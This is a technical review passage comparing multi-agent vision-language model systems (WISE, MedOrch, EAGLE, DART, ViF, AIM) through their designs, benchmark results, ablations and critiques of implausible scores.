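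Most debates end much sooner. Strong models needed fewer than 1.5 rounds on average and weaker ones about 2.5, although the debate with the most models needed nearly four. Cherian and colleagues put the average for three Solvers and three Reflectors at about two rounds, or 30 calls per problem. Self-consistency, as they describe it, uses eight calls per model, so the GPT-4.1 baseline that scored 63.2% used roughly a quarter as many calls. Stopping early isn't always a good sign, since debates in which a model reviewed only itself ended sooner, which the paper attributes to the model's inability to recognise its own mistakes.

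With the same three models, a round of WISE cost about 9% more than a round of ReConcile and took 11 seconds instead of 6. WISE scored 58.2% on the problems for grades 5 and 6, compared with 50.0% for ReConcile.

### A mediator for medical images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a simpler division of roles in *Mediator-Guided Multi-Agent Collaboration among Open-Source Models for Medical Decision-Making*. In their system, MedOrch, three VLMs act as experts and answer a question about a medical image. A text-only language model, the mediator, compares the answers and decides whether to continue. If it finds a serious conflict or unclear reasoning, it sends the experts concerned a summary of the other experts' views and a question about the point in dispute. These experts each answer once more, and a text-only judge chooses the final answer based on the whole exchange.

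The mediator fills the roles of WISE's Reflectors and orchestrator, and the judge replaces the statistical aggregation. Unlike WISE's Solvers, the experts receive each other's views, through a mediator whose prompt describes it as "the final authority on medical decisions". This may pressure an expert to change a correct first answer.

With three models of 32 to 34 billion parameters, MedOrch averaged 67.0% on four medical VQA benchmarks. HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, the best of the three, averaged 64.3% alone. A vote averaged 61.8%, and a judge without discussion averaged 62.2%. With three 7B models, MedOrch averaged 63.4%, only 0.6 points above the best of them. Three copies of HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B performed worse than three different models, and Chen and colleagues advise against using identical agents.

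On a fifth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, MedOrch's group of 7B models beat its best member on six of eight image types, by 0.5 to 5.7 points, but fell far short on the other two. On ultrasound, the group scored 60.3%, while HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B alone scored 76.4%. On retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography, the scores were 70.8% and 80.5%. The other two experts were much weaker than HuatuoGPT on both image types, and the judge had no measure of which expert was reliable. Error rates like those WISE estimates might have narrowed these gaps, as long as the two weaker models did not often agree on the same wrong answer.

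Chen and colleagues tested whether experts just give in to a majority by running MedOrch with only two, so that neither could be outnumbered. On PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue images, HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B scored 62.6% alone and 64.3% with the weaker LLaVA-Next-34B. The researchers interpret the gain as real collaboration, but it could also come from the mediator and judge, which both run on Qwen2.5-32B, a capable language model that the single-model baseline lacks. The judge's ability matters, since replacing the judge with a 7B model lowered the three-expert system's score on another benchmark, PMC-VQA, from 50.5% to 43.4%. MedOrch takes only about twice as long as a single model because the experts run in parallel and the mediator questions each at most once.

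## EAGLE and DART: settling disagreements by checking the image

The agents in WISE and MedOrch communicate only in text, so two of them can agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the image. EAGLE, the system in *Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), has each agent draw grounding boxes around the image regions its answer rests on. It compares the boxes as well as the answers to decide whether the agents should revise. *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead calls separate vision tools, such as an object detector, to check the disputed point when agents disagree.

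### EAGLE's pilot study

Wang and colleagues first tested whether boxes help predict which answers are right. Three VLMs independently answered the 300 questions of MMVP, a benchmark about fine visual details, and drew boxes around their evidence. The boxes counted as aligned if each model's boxes overlapped enough with those of both other models. When the models disagreed, the majority answer counted as the group's.

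| Answers | Boxes | Questions | Group right | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous | Aligned | 107 | 92 | 86.0 |
| Unanimous | Not aligned | 85 | 66 | 77.6 |
| Split | Aligned | 0 | | |
| Split | Not aligned | 108 | 57 | 52.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agreement is more reliable when the agents also point to the same regions. The evidence is only suggestive, because the gap between the first two rows is 8.3 points, about 1.5 standard errors, and could easily be chance. Even if the gap is real, it might only reflect easy questions, since one prominent object would lead the models to both the same box and the right answer.

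The gap between unanimous and split answers is much larger. When answers split, the majority is right 52.8% of the time, which is little better than chance because MMVP questions have two options.

The empty row is surprising, because two models can easily draw boxes around the same animal and count its spots differently. The boxes were aligned in 56% of the cases where the models agreed, but in none of the 108 where they disagreed. That is hard to explain if the measure depended only on where the boxes were.

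The pilot also indicates that split answers are by far the best candidates for revision. To break even, the repair rate would have to be 1.1 times the spoiling rate for split answers, 3.5 times for unanimous answers without aligned boxes, and 6.1 times for unanimous answers with them. The boxes therefore provide a way to select some unanimous answers for revision as well.

### The five stages

EAGLE uses Qwen3-VL-32B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and InternVL3.5-38B as agents and needs no training.

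1. **Routing.** A small text-only model, Llama-3.2-1B, reads the question and decides whether the evidence is a single object, a relation between objects, the whole scene, or a precise detail such as a number. Each type comes with an instruction on what to box. For "Is the fork left of the plate?", agents must box both objects.
2. **Grounded answer.** Each agent independently writes its reasoning, a one-sentence claim about what the image shows, its boxes and an answer.
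3. **Diagnosis.** The system compares the answers, boxes and claims. If all agents give the same answer and the evidence of every pair is aligned, it returns that answer and stops.
4. **Grounded revision.** Otherwise, each agent answers again with the image, its own earlier output, the other agents' outputs and a summary of which pairs agree. The prompt says to treat these as references and to keep the earlier answer if the image still supports it.
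5. **Arbitration.** If the agents still don't meet the condition for stopping, a rule based on votes and evidence picks the final answer.

The diagnosis compares two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This is the Jaccard index from Critic-V applied to areas. Two boxes match if their IoU is above 0.4. For example, if one 100 × 100 pixel box lies 40 pixels to the right of another, they share 6,000 pixels and cover 14,000, so their IoU is 0.43 and they match. If the shift is 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33 and they no longer match.

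An answer can rest on several boxes, so EAGLE also calculates how well one agent's boxes cover another's:

Cov(i → j) = (agent *i*'s boxes that match a box of agent *j*) / (all of agent *i*'s boxes).

Two agents are spatially aligned only if Cov(i → j) and Cov(j → i) are both 1. If one agent boxes the fork and the plate and the other boxes only the plate, the two values are 1/2 and 1, so the agents aren't aligned. The formula is undefined for an agent without boxes, although the prompt allows an empty list when no particular region is decisive. Wang and colleagues don't explain how EAGLE handles that case.

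Agents can also box the same region and describe it differently. One might claim that the place setting by the window has a fork, and the other that it has only a knife. Llama-3.2-1B therefore checks whether the claims in each pair are compatible. A pair has aligned evidence only if both its boxes and its claims pass their checks.

Arbitration starts with the answer with the most votes and accepts the first answer that at least two agents support with aligned evidence. If no answer qualifies, it returns the one with the most votes and breaks ties in favour of the strongest individual model that supplied boxes.

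With three agents, this rule can never overturn a majority, so it amounts to a majority vote with a sensible tie-break. Only one answer can have two or more supporters, and the rule selects it whether or not their evidence is aligned. If all three answers differ, no answer has a group of supporters to check. Aligned evidence could defeat a larger group only with at least five agents, for example when two aligned agents oppose three unaligned ones.

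### The backpack and two harder cases

In the main example, the question is about the colour of a backpack carried by a person in the left corner of a photograph. GLM and InternVL drew boxes around the backpack and answered grey. Qwen mistook a white chair above the person for the backpack and answered white. In the revision round, Qwen's prompt included the other models' boxes and claims. Qwen then discarded the chair and changed its answer to grey.

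This example shows how a box can locate a mistake. The statement "The backpack is grey" contradicts Qwen's answer, and the box adds the coordinates of the object that the other two models' answers refer to. But grey already had two votes in the first round, so a plain vote would have given the same final answer.

In another case, revision did change the result. Asked how many spots an animal had, GLM and InternVL answered five and Qwen correctly answered six. InternVL changed its answer to six after revision, so the correct answer had a majority. In an ordinary debate on the same question, Qwen gave up its correct answer and the group settled on five.

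In a third case, the question is whether the letter J is visible in a photograph of part of a keyboard. All three EAGLE agents correctly answered no in the first round. In the ordinary debate, two of the same models initially answered yes because they assumed a complete row of keys. EAGLE's advantage here came before the agents exchanged anything, probably from the instruction to tie the answer to visible evidence. Giving that instruction to a single model would be a useful control, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

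### Results on six benchmarks

The table gives accuracy in per cent. GQA covers objects and their relations, WhatsUp covers spatial relations, and V* covers small details in large images. MME consists of yes/no questions, and an adapted version of MC-Bench has questions about pairs of images. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each benchmark except V* (191) and MMVP (300).

| Method | GQA | MME | V* | WhatsUp | MMVP | MC-Bench | Average |
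| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.7 | 83.6 | 27.8 | 92.3 | 75.3 | 68.0 | 66.28 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 52.0 | 78.5 | 33.5 | 90.3 | 76.0 | 53.0 | 63.89 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 49.2 | 78.0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 58.40 |
| Qwen, self-consistency | 49.7 | 84.2 | 27.2 | 93.1 | 75.3 | 68.6 | 66.36 |
| Qwen, Self-Refine | 9.6 | 30.6 | 22.0 | 35.5 | 60.3 | 27.1 | 30.85 |
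| Debate with a vote | 57.5 | 85.2 | 28.3 | 96.4 | 77.7 | 72.8 | 69.64 |
| ReConcile | 56.8 | 84.9 | 27.2 | 95.9 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 69.24 |
| DART | 57.7 | 84.4 | 29.8 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 73.1 | 70.15 |
| EAGLE | 60.3 | 87.9 | 33.0 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 75.4 | 72.69 |

EAGLE scores an average of 6.4 points higher than the best single model and 3.1 higher than debate with a vote. It also makes fewer VLM calls, averaging 4.09 per question compared with 4.29 for debate with a vote and 5.32 for DART. EAGLE uses three calls for the first answers and three more for a revision round, so its average implies that about 36% of questions go to revision. Its count excludes calls to the small text model that routes questions and compares claims.

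Wang and colleagues also rank the multi-agent methods by average accuracy divided by the number of calls, and EAGLE comes first. This measure isn't very informative, since a single answer from Qwen would score 66.28 and EAGLE scores 17.79.

The baselines do not include a plain vote over the three models' first answers, so for most benchmarks the effect of exchange can't be separated from the effect of combining models. The pilot includes such a vote for MMVP, which was right on 215 of 300 questions (92 + 66 + 57), or 71.7%. That is lower than Qwen or GLM scored alone, while debate reached 77.7% and EAGLE 80.3%. If the set-ups are comparable, the exchange helped on this benchmark, but the pilot's prompt may have differed from the others. The other five benchmarks have no such figure.

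The settings may also favour EAGLE. Wang and colleagues chose one revision round and an IoU threshold of 0.4 because these scored best in their tests, apparently on the same benchmarks. The competing debates used a standard three rounds. DART ran with new agents but kept its original tools, including the small VLM InternVL-2.5, so newer tools might reduce EAGLE's lead over it.

### Two sets of implausible scores

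Self-Refine cut Qwen's average from 66.28 to 30.85. This drop is too large to take at face value, although revision can substantially hurt performance, as it did for the small VLMs that He and colleagues asked to find problems with their answers. *MME* (2023) gives 50% as the accuracy of random guessing on its yes/no questions, but Qwen fell from 83.6% to 30.6% on them with Self-Refine. To fall that far, it would have had to reverse at least 63% of its right answers, even though the prompt told it to keep any answer the image still supported.

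A broken answer format seems a more likely cause. In the Self-Refine prompt, the final answer goes in a field named "revised_answer", while the other methods use "answer". A scoring program that looked for "answer" could have missed many valid responses, though not all, since Self-Refine still scored 60.3% on MMVP.

Other results also suggest that the collapse is an artefact. When Sivakumaran and colleagues applied Self-Refine to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy changed by +0.5, −2.3 and −0.2 points on three benchmarks. Ding and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller relative of the model in EAGLE, to reconsider its answers, and it changed hardly any of them.

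The V* scores are suspicious for every method. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 84.8% for Qwen3-VL-32B in its reasoning mode without tools, and 91.1% for the non-reasoning version with tools. The same model scores 27.8% in the EAGLE comparison. *Guided Visual Search as a Core Mechanism in Multimodal LLMs* (Wu and Xie, 2023), which introduced V*, reports 36.0% for random guessing, higher than every V* score in the table.

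Shrinking the large images could make small details unreadable, but the models should then score about as well as random guessing. Scores below that level point to a problem with how the models received the answer options or how the program matched their answers. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, but they checked 100 of the final judgements by hand and found strong agreement with people, so any scoring fault may be confined to particular benchmarks or methods.

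Leaving out V* barely changes the ranking. EAGLE averages 80.6% on the other five benchmarks, DART 78.2%, debate with a vote 77.9% and Qwen alone 74.0%. The V* column is poor evidence about debate on fine details, especially as EAGLE leads ordinary debate there by only nine questions.

### Ablations and over-revision

Wang and colleagues tested EAGLE on GQA, MME, WhatsUp and MC-Bench, removing parts one at a time. The table also includes the average result for ordinary debate on the same four benchmarks.

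| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Full EAGLE | 80.70 |
| Plain vote instead of arbitration | 79.30 |
| No early exit | 79.20 |
| Revision without the diagnosis | 78.85 |
| Revision without the other agents' outputs | 78.70 |
| Revision without the agent's own earlier output | 78.32 |
| Ordinary debate with a vote | 77.98 |
| No routing | 77.52 |
| No boxes | 77.45 |

Without boxes, EAGLE does no better than ordinary debate, which is the best evidence that the boxes matter. It also does no better when agents get only a general instruction to draw boxes, so boxes seem to help only when the routing step tells all agents to mark the same kind of evidence. Routing mattered most on WhatsUp, where accuracy fell from 99.2% to 94.3% without it. Spatial questions need boxes around both objects, and agents without specific instructions may mark just one.

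Removing the other agents' outputs from the revision prompt lowered EAGLE's score by 2.0 points. A similar control in *The Cost of Consensus* showed no gain from exchange, but its agents were identical text models. EAGLE's agents are different models and exchange image locations, so their outputs give one another more new information.

Replacing arbitration with a vote lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, which is puzzling because the two rules can differ only when all three agents give different answers. MME questions have two possible answers, so three valid answers always produce a majority, yet accuracy on MME also fell by 1.4 points. Invalid answers, variation between runs or an undescribed difference in the code might explain the drop. Whatever the cause, the result is weak evidence for using boxes to pick the final answer.

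When the early exit was switched off, every question went through revision, including those on which the agents already agreed and their evidence aligned, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Most answers to those questions are already right, and Wang and colleagues call the harm from revising them unnecessarily "over-revision".

They also varied the maximum number of rounds and found that one revision worked best. Because accuracy rose and then fell, the repair and spoiling rates seem to have got worse in later rounds, since constant rates would normally move accuracy in one direction. A plausible reason is that the first revision fixes the easy errors, while later rounds give agents more chances to abandon right answers.

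### DART: disagreement as a reason to call a tool

DART's agents are three small VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Ovis2, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The system works in five steps.

1. Each agent gives an answer, its reasoning and a confidence score.
2. A text-only language model, the recruiter, identifies what the agents disagree about and chooses tools that could settle it.
3. Another language model compares each agent's response with each tool's output and records 1 for agreement or 0 for disagreement. An agent's agreement score is the average, so agreeing with two of three tools gives 0.67.
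4. Each agent answers again with the grouped answers, tool outputs and agreement scores in its prompt.
5. A VLM, the aggregator, chooses one of the revised answers.

The specialised tools are GroundingDINO, which locates objects named in text; YOLOv11, an object detector; a text reader; and a model trained for spatial relations. InternVL-2.5, a general VLM, provides captions, attribute descriptions and a further assessment of the reasoning.

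One question about a photograph of a parking meter asks which days enforcement is off. Ovis2 correctly answered weekends, but the other two agents were wrong. The recruiter noticed that they disagreed about the text on the meter and called the text reader, which returned "M-F 9am-6pm". The other two agents then inferred the right answer from these enforcement hours.

The table compares DART with the strongest alternatives on A-OKVQA (questions that also require world knowledge), MMMU (university-level subjects) and NaturalBench (natural images chosen to be hard for VLMs).

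| Method | A-OKVQA | MMMU | NaturalBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single answer from a DART agent | 61.3 | 58.8 | 79.2 |
| Best self-consistency, five answers | 64.6 | 60.8 | 80.1 |
| Mixed debate with a vote | 64.2 | 63.1 | 80.6 |
| Mixed debate with a judge | 65.5 | 63.1 | 81.3 |
| DART, three copies of one model | 65.3 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| DART, three different models | 68.9 | 65.5 | 82.5 |

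DART beats debate with a judge by 1.2 to 3.4 points. It also beats two older systems, ViperGPT and Chameleon, which plan their tool calls from the question alone and score 49.9% and 47.5% on A-OKVQA. Using three copies of one model reduces the gain, probably because the recruiter has fewer disagreements to act on. Sivakumaran and colleagues counted an average of 0.49 disagreements per question with copies and 1.32 with different models.

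Their ablations on A-OKVQA separate the effect of tools from that of revision. An aggregator picked the final answer in all four cases.

| | No revision | One revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | 59.4 | 65.7 |
| Tools | 62.5 | 68.9 |

Tools add about 3 points and revision among the agents adds about 6, whether or not the other is used. Revision therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total gain, although the system's main novelty is its use of tools. A-OKVQA answers are short free text, so some of the gain from revision may come from agents adopting wording closer to the reference answers. Without tools, the system has little advantage over sampling five answers from Ovis2 alone, which reaches 64.6%.

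The tools were most useful in combination. Accuracy was 66.7% with only the specialised tools and 65.6% with only InternVL-2.5's contributions, about the same as with no tools. Removing only GroundingDINO lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but removing only the object detector did not lower it. Replacing every specialised tool with InternVL-2.5 lowered accuracy to 66.0%.

As with EAGLE, one revision was enough. DART scored 68.9% after the first round, 68.4% after the second and 68.5% after the third, differences too small to show that the extra rounds did harm. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that the first round settles most major disagreements, and that in later rounds the agents tend to pursue minor ones that distract from the question.

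On a set of questions about 3D medical scans, DART used MedGemma 4B as an additional tool. It scored 57.8%, compared with 56.4% for Qwen2.5-VL alone and 53.7% for debate with a vote. The comparison doesn't include MedGemma on its own, so the gain over debate might come mostly from access to a medical model.

DART is also slow, taking 32.8 seconds per question compared with 21.8 for debate with a vote and 0.16 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone. Sivakumaran and colleagues attribute the extra time over debate to inefficient tool calls. DART generates fewer tokens than the debates, about 930 per question compared with 1,030 to 1,200.

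### How boxes and tools can mislead

Sivakumaran and colleagues chose specialised tools partly because earlier work had found them better than VLMs at particular visual tasks. Newer VLMs have caught up at locating objects. RefCOCO and its variants test whether a model can draw a box around the object a phrase describes. *InternVL3.5* (2025) lists an average of 86.6% for Grounding-DINO-L, a large version of DART's locating tool, and 89.1% for InternVL3.5-38B. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives 91.1 to 91.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Even Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of DART's agents, reaches 87.1% according to *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), although that average may cover different parts of the test.

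A separate tool can still help if it makes different mistakes from the agents. That may be why GroundingDINO improved DART even though Qwen2.5-VL could locate objects about as well. The tool may also have helped because DART never prompts its agents for boxes, so it supplies information they might have produced themselves. Giving DART's agents EAGLE's box instructions would distinguish between the two explanations.

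An agent's box comes from the same model as its answer, so it isn't independent evidence. EAGLE's revision prompt requires the answer before the boxes, so the model can settle on an answer first and then mark a region that fits it. A correctly placed box also doesn't guarantee a correct reading. If all three agents box the knife handle by the window and claim it is a fork, EAGLE will find their evidence aligned and stop. In the pilot, 15 of the 107 unanimous answers with aligned boxes were wrong.

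EAGLE's agents exchange box coordinates, not cropped image regions, so a receiving agent has to re-examine its own copy of the image. This works only if the agent's encoder preserves the detail in question. The check gives each agent a specific region to examine, much as LookBack gives a critic narrow questions.

Tools can also miss objects. Wu and Xie's system searched V* images step by step, zooming in on likely regions, and scored 75.4%. When they used GroundingDINO to find the objects directly, the score fell to 62.3%, still well above the 45.0% of a similar model without search. They note that ordinary detectors have difficulty with very large images. If GroundingDINO fails to find a small fork, that failure could therefore be mistaken for proof that there is no fork.

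DART's prompts make such errors more dangerous. The recruiter's prompt describes the spatial tool as having "perfect understanding of spatial relations", and the agents' prompt instructs them to treat tool outputs as factual unless they notice a mistake. A wrong output reaches all three agents at once and also lowers the agreement score of any agent that contradicts it. These scores were poor estimates of correctness. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.49, compared with 0.39 for the agents' stated confidence. Removing the scores still lowered accuracy slightly, from 68.9% to 67.8%.

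The two systems also differ in which errors they can catch. DART calls tools to resolve disagreements, so a mistake that all agents share may never trigger a check. EAGLE can send a unanimous answer to revision if the boxes differ. By the pilot's measure, this would have sent 19 of the 34 unanimous errors to revision, along with 66 unanimous answers that were already right.

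## ViF and AIM: what is lost when agents describe images in words

EAGLE's agents exchange the coordinates of image regions, but they still tell each other what those regions show only in text. A description leaves out most of an image, and it may contain errors that the next agent accepts as fact. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Multi-Agent System*, studied how such errors spread and built ViF (short for "visual flow"), which passes some image tokens from one agent to the next. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *AIM*, compared debates in which agents exchange text, graphs of objects, or pieces cut out of the image.

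### How errors grow along a chain of agents

An agent can misread the image, or it can repeat a false statement from an earlier agent. Yu and colleagues call the combination "hallucination snowballing". In the dinner-table example, one agent might write that all four places have a fork, when the one by the window is missing. The next might add that this fork lies under the napkin, and a third would then have two statements in its prompt implying that the fork is there.

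The agents in these experiments revise one another's answers instead of voting. A critic suggests improvements to each answer before the next agent rewrites it. Yu and colleagues tested four arrangements of agents. In the linear one, the answer passes along a single chain. In the layered one, each group passes its answers to the next group. The random one has random one-way connections, and in the "circular" one every agent can reach every other.

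They looked for the cause in the models' attention. When a VLM generates a token, it gives each token already in its context a weight that determines how much that token influences the result. These weights add up to 1. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave image tokens an average share of 0.165 in the first agent turn. The share fell to 0.099 by the tenth turn and 0.063 by the twentieth, 62% below the first. Attention to the instructions, which include the earlier agents' text, rose by a similar amount. Five other small VLMs from the LLaVA and Qwen families showed the same pattern.

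Part of this drop probably occurs because the prompt gets longer with each turn. The attention weights add up to 1, so more text leaves less attention for the image even if the model treats the image as before. A control with equally long but irrelevant text would show how much of the drop comes from reliance on other agents, but Yu and colleagues do not report one.

They also tested which image tokens matter most by setting tokens' vectors to zero in the model's middle layers. With all tokens intact, LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 85.2% on POPE. Zeroing a quarter of a randomly chosen set lowered the score to 78.9%. Zeroing a quarter of the tokens whose attention rises to a single peak in the middle layers lowered it to 52.9%, about the level of guessing. These peaked tokens mostly lie on the objects the question is about. They made up 1.22% of image tokens in the first turn and only 0.10% in the twentieth.

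With all the peaked tokens deleted, the score was 25.3%. A model that had only lost access to the image should still get about half of the yes/no questions right, so the deletion seems to have disrupted the model's answers in other ways too.

### Measuring the growth

Yu and colleagues define a snowballing score for a group of *N* agents:

HS = (1/N) · Σ h(i) / (1 + e^(D/2 − d(i))).

Here h(i) is the severity of an agent's hallucination, which GPT-5 rates from 0 to 100, d(i) is the distance the hallucination has spread, and *D* is the total distance through the system. If *D* is 20, a hallucination that spreads 5 steps counts for less than 1% of its severity, one that spreads 10 steps for half, and one that spreads 15 steps for 99%. Errors that later agents soon correct therefore barely affect the score.

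The table gives this score and the accuracy on POPE for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before and after adding ViF.

| Arrangement | Snowballing score | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layered | 21.5 → 13.9 | 87.0 → 89.2 |
| Random | 23.4 → 15.0 | 90.4 → 93.0 |
| Linear | 25.7 → 16.4 | 88.6 → 90.4 |
| Circular | 29.1 → 17.0 | 91.0 → 93.3 |

The snowballing score is a poor predictor of which arrangement is most accurate. The circular arrangement has the worst score but the highest accuracy, while the layered one has the best score but the lowest accuracy. This may be because denser connections spread corrections as well as errors.

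Varying the number of turns gives better evidence of harm. Without ViF, performance started to decline at around five turns and was below that of a single agent by the twentieth. EAGLE and DART also did best with a single revision, although their agents used different models and worked in parallel.

### Passing image tokens to the next agent

ViF adds a second message to the text that agents exchange.

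1. While an agent processes the image, ViF selects the image tokens whose attention peaks in the middle layers.
2. A small added network combines these tokens with the instructions, so that they carry information relevant to the task.
3. ViF inserts the result into the next agent's input, between that agent's own image tokens and the text. Each token keeps its original position in the image.
4. In the middle layers, ViF also moves some attention from the instructions and little-used image tokens to the remaining image tokens. In the last layers, it moves some attention back to the instructions.

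ViF raised the average scores of six models with about 7 billion parameters by a relative 2.4 to 3.8% across eight benchmarks. The gains were slightly larger for bigger models, at 4.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 4.4% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B. On HallBench, a hand-made test for hallucinations, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score rose from 56.9 to 60.1. ViF made LLaVA-NeXT-7B roughly 8 to 13% slower and LLaVA-NeXT-34B less than 4% slower.

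These gains may not come only from the relayed tokens. ViF's second training stage also updates the language model, and the baselines appear not to have had the same extra training. When Yu and colleagues removed three quarters of the relayed tokens, LLaVA-NeXT-7B still scored 91.7% on POPE, compared with 93.3% with full ViF and 91.0% without ViF. On HallBench, the scores were 54.1, 55.7 and 53.1, in the same order.

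The choice of tokens matters, though. Relaying an averaged, compressed version of the image lowered the HallBench score from 53.1 to 46.7. Five existing methods for reducing hallucination in single models also lowered average performance, by 0.5 to 2.6%, when applied to every agent in the circular arrangement. This supports the view that errors passed between agents need a separate remedy.

ViF requires access to a model's internal vectors, so it can't work with models available only through a company's API. The vectors also have no shared meaning across models with different encoders. ViF therefore suits groups of identical agents, whereas WISE and DART gained most from mixing models.

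### Graphs as messages

Another way to preserve detail is to give the agents' messages a fixed structure. In *A Picture Is Worth a Graph*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced Blueprint Debate on Graph, in which agents edit a shared graph of objects and relations. They argue that when agents debate in ordinary text, summaries replace specific observations with general terms, and frequent but irrelevant concepts draw attention away from the question. In one of their examples, a question about a tundra food web depends on lichen, but the text debate drifted towards the "ecosystem" in general.

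A VLM first builds a graph of the objects and relations relevant to the question, with a suggested limit of 20 objects. A proponent then improves this graph, and an opponent looks for flaws and changes it. A moderator merges the two versions and gives an answer. If the debate continues, the next round starts from the opponent's graph.

For the dinner table, the graph might contain four plates, four knives and three forks, with a relation such as "left of" between each fork and its plate. An agent that adds a fourth fork has to attach it to a particular place, which the opponent can then check. Zheng and colleagues reported the best results of the time on ScienceQA and MMBench. But the other agents receive the graph as words, so it can still omit whatever the agent that wrote it overlooked, such as the shape of the handle by the window.

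### Text, graphs and cropped regions compared

In AIM, an agent can send a cropped region of the image to the other agents, which process it as an image. A VLM generally handles a crop as a separate picture, so a small object gets more image tokens than it would in the full photograph. Unlike a sentence, a crop can therefore recover detail that the encoder lost from the full photograph.

Fan and colleagues ran the same debate with each of the seven combinations of text, graphs and crops. One agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides after at most five rounds. All three run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The graphs follow the blueprint design. AIM itself chooses one combination for each question before the debate starts.

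The table covers GQA, OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and VCR (common-sense questions about film scenes). Token counts are averages per question. FaithScore runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean fewer hallucinations.

| Agents exchange | GQA (%) | GQA tokens | GQA FaithScore | OKVQA (%) | VCR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 68.9 | 6,615 | 0.61 | 89.8 | 77.6 |
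| Graphs | 60.6 | 8,921 | 0.50 | 89.6 | 78.4 |
| Crops | 71.2 | 6,455 | 0.64 | 90.4 | 79.2 |
| Text and graphs | 70.8 | 6,997 | 0.64 | 89.8 | 77.6 |
| Text and crops | 77.6 | 6,060 | 0.71 | 93.4 | 79.8 |
| Graphs and crops | 76.4 | 6,612 | 0.66 | 91.2 | 81.1 |
| All three | 77.5 | 7,833 | 0.69 | 93.5 | 79.6 |
| AIM's choice | 80.1 | 6,334 | 0.72 | 93.8 | 84.2 |

Adding crops to a text debate raised accuracy on GQA by 8.7 points, while adding graphs raised it by 1.9. On OKVQA and VCR, crops added 3.6 and 2.2 points and graphs added nothing. This is good evidence that the pixels themselves help, since graphs also add information, but in words. Text with crops also used fewer tokens on GQA than text alone, which Fan and colleagues attribute to shorter descriptions and fewer rounds.

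Crops alone did much worse than crops with text. A crop shows an object in detail, but not why the object matters or how it helps answer the question. In a debate about forks, a crop of a napkin and a handle is far more useful with the objection that the handle belongs to a knife.

Graphs alone came last on GQA. This is surprising because GQA is based on graphs of the objects and relations in its images, so the format should suit its questions. Perhaps the graphs that Gemini builds omit objects or attributes needed to answer the questions.

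Fan and colleagues also had agents exchange only the coordinates of the regions, and they report a "substantial accuracy drop" without giving a figure. This doesn't contradict EAGLE's results, because EAGLE uses coordinates mainly to test whether agents agree. Still, it suggests that EAGLE might do better if its agents exchanged the regions themselves.

### The missing baseline

*AIM* does not compare debate with a single agent or a simple vote in either its main results or its appendix. It only compares debates with each other, so the results show which form of exchange works best in a debate but not whether debate is worthwhile. The omission is odd because AIM starts every question with a single agent's answer, and scoring those answers would have taken almost no extra work.

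The crops may also help without any debate. In LOCI, relevant crops alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on V* by more than five points. If a single agent with crops performed as well as AIM's debating agents, the benefit would come from looking at the image more closely, and the criticism would add little.

Averaged over the four image benchmarks, AIM uses 2,203 tokens for its first answer and 4,773 for the debate. With the same total number of tokens, a single agent could instead produce three such answers, each with proposed image regions, and vote on them.

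### How AIM chooses the form of exchange

AIM's router, which chooses a combination, bases its choice on one structured response to the question from the first agent. The agent gives an answer with its reasoning and confidence, the strongest reason the answer might be wrong, and the evidence that would show whether it is right. The agent also proposes up to three image regions, each with a caption and a confidence score.

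From this response, AIM extracts 109 features, which describe:

- what kind of evidence the question needs, such as a count or a position
- how uncertain the first answer is, including words such as "maybe"
- whether the proposed regions seem to contain the missing evidence
- how much new information each form of exchange would add.

Two small statistical models use these features to predict the probability of a correct answer and the number of tokens for each of the seven combinations. Fan and colleagues trained them on 500 questions from other datasets, running all seven debates on each question. This took 27.7 million tokens, at an estimated cost of $31.

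AIM then discards combinations with a predicted probability below 0.52. If all are below 0.52, it takes the one with the highest probability. Otherwise, it also discards any combination if adding another form of exchange would raise the probability by more than 0.08, then picks the one that uses the fewest resources of those left.

Suppose the predictions for the fork question are as follows.

| Agents exchange | Predicted probability | Predicted tokens |
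| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphs | 0.45 | 8,900 |
| Text | 0.58 | 6,600 |
| Crops | 0.70 | 5,000 |
| Text and crops | 0.75 | 6,100 |
| All three | 0.77 | 7,800 |

If we consider only these five options, graphs fail the threshold. AIM rules out text by itself because adding crops would raise its probability by 0.17. It keeps crops by themselves because the larger combinations improve on them by at most 0.07, and it selects crops because they use the fewest tokens of the remaining options. The 0.08 margin therefore sets how much predicted accuracy AIM can lose to save tokens.

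On the four image benchmarks, which also include VQA-v2, AIM averaged 86.5%, compared with 83.7% for always using text and crops. A simpler router using only features of the question averaged 85.6%, about 70% of AIM's gain over text and crops, so the type of question seems to provide most of the useful information. On questions about objects, attributes and actions, text with crops was most often the combination that used the fewest resources to reach a correct answer. On questions about counts and positions, it was most often graphs with crops.

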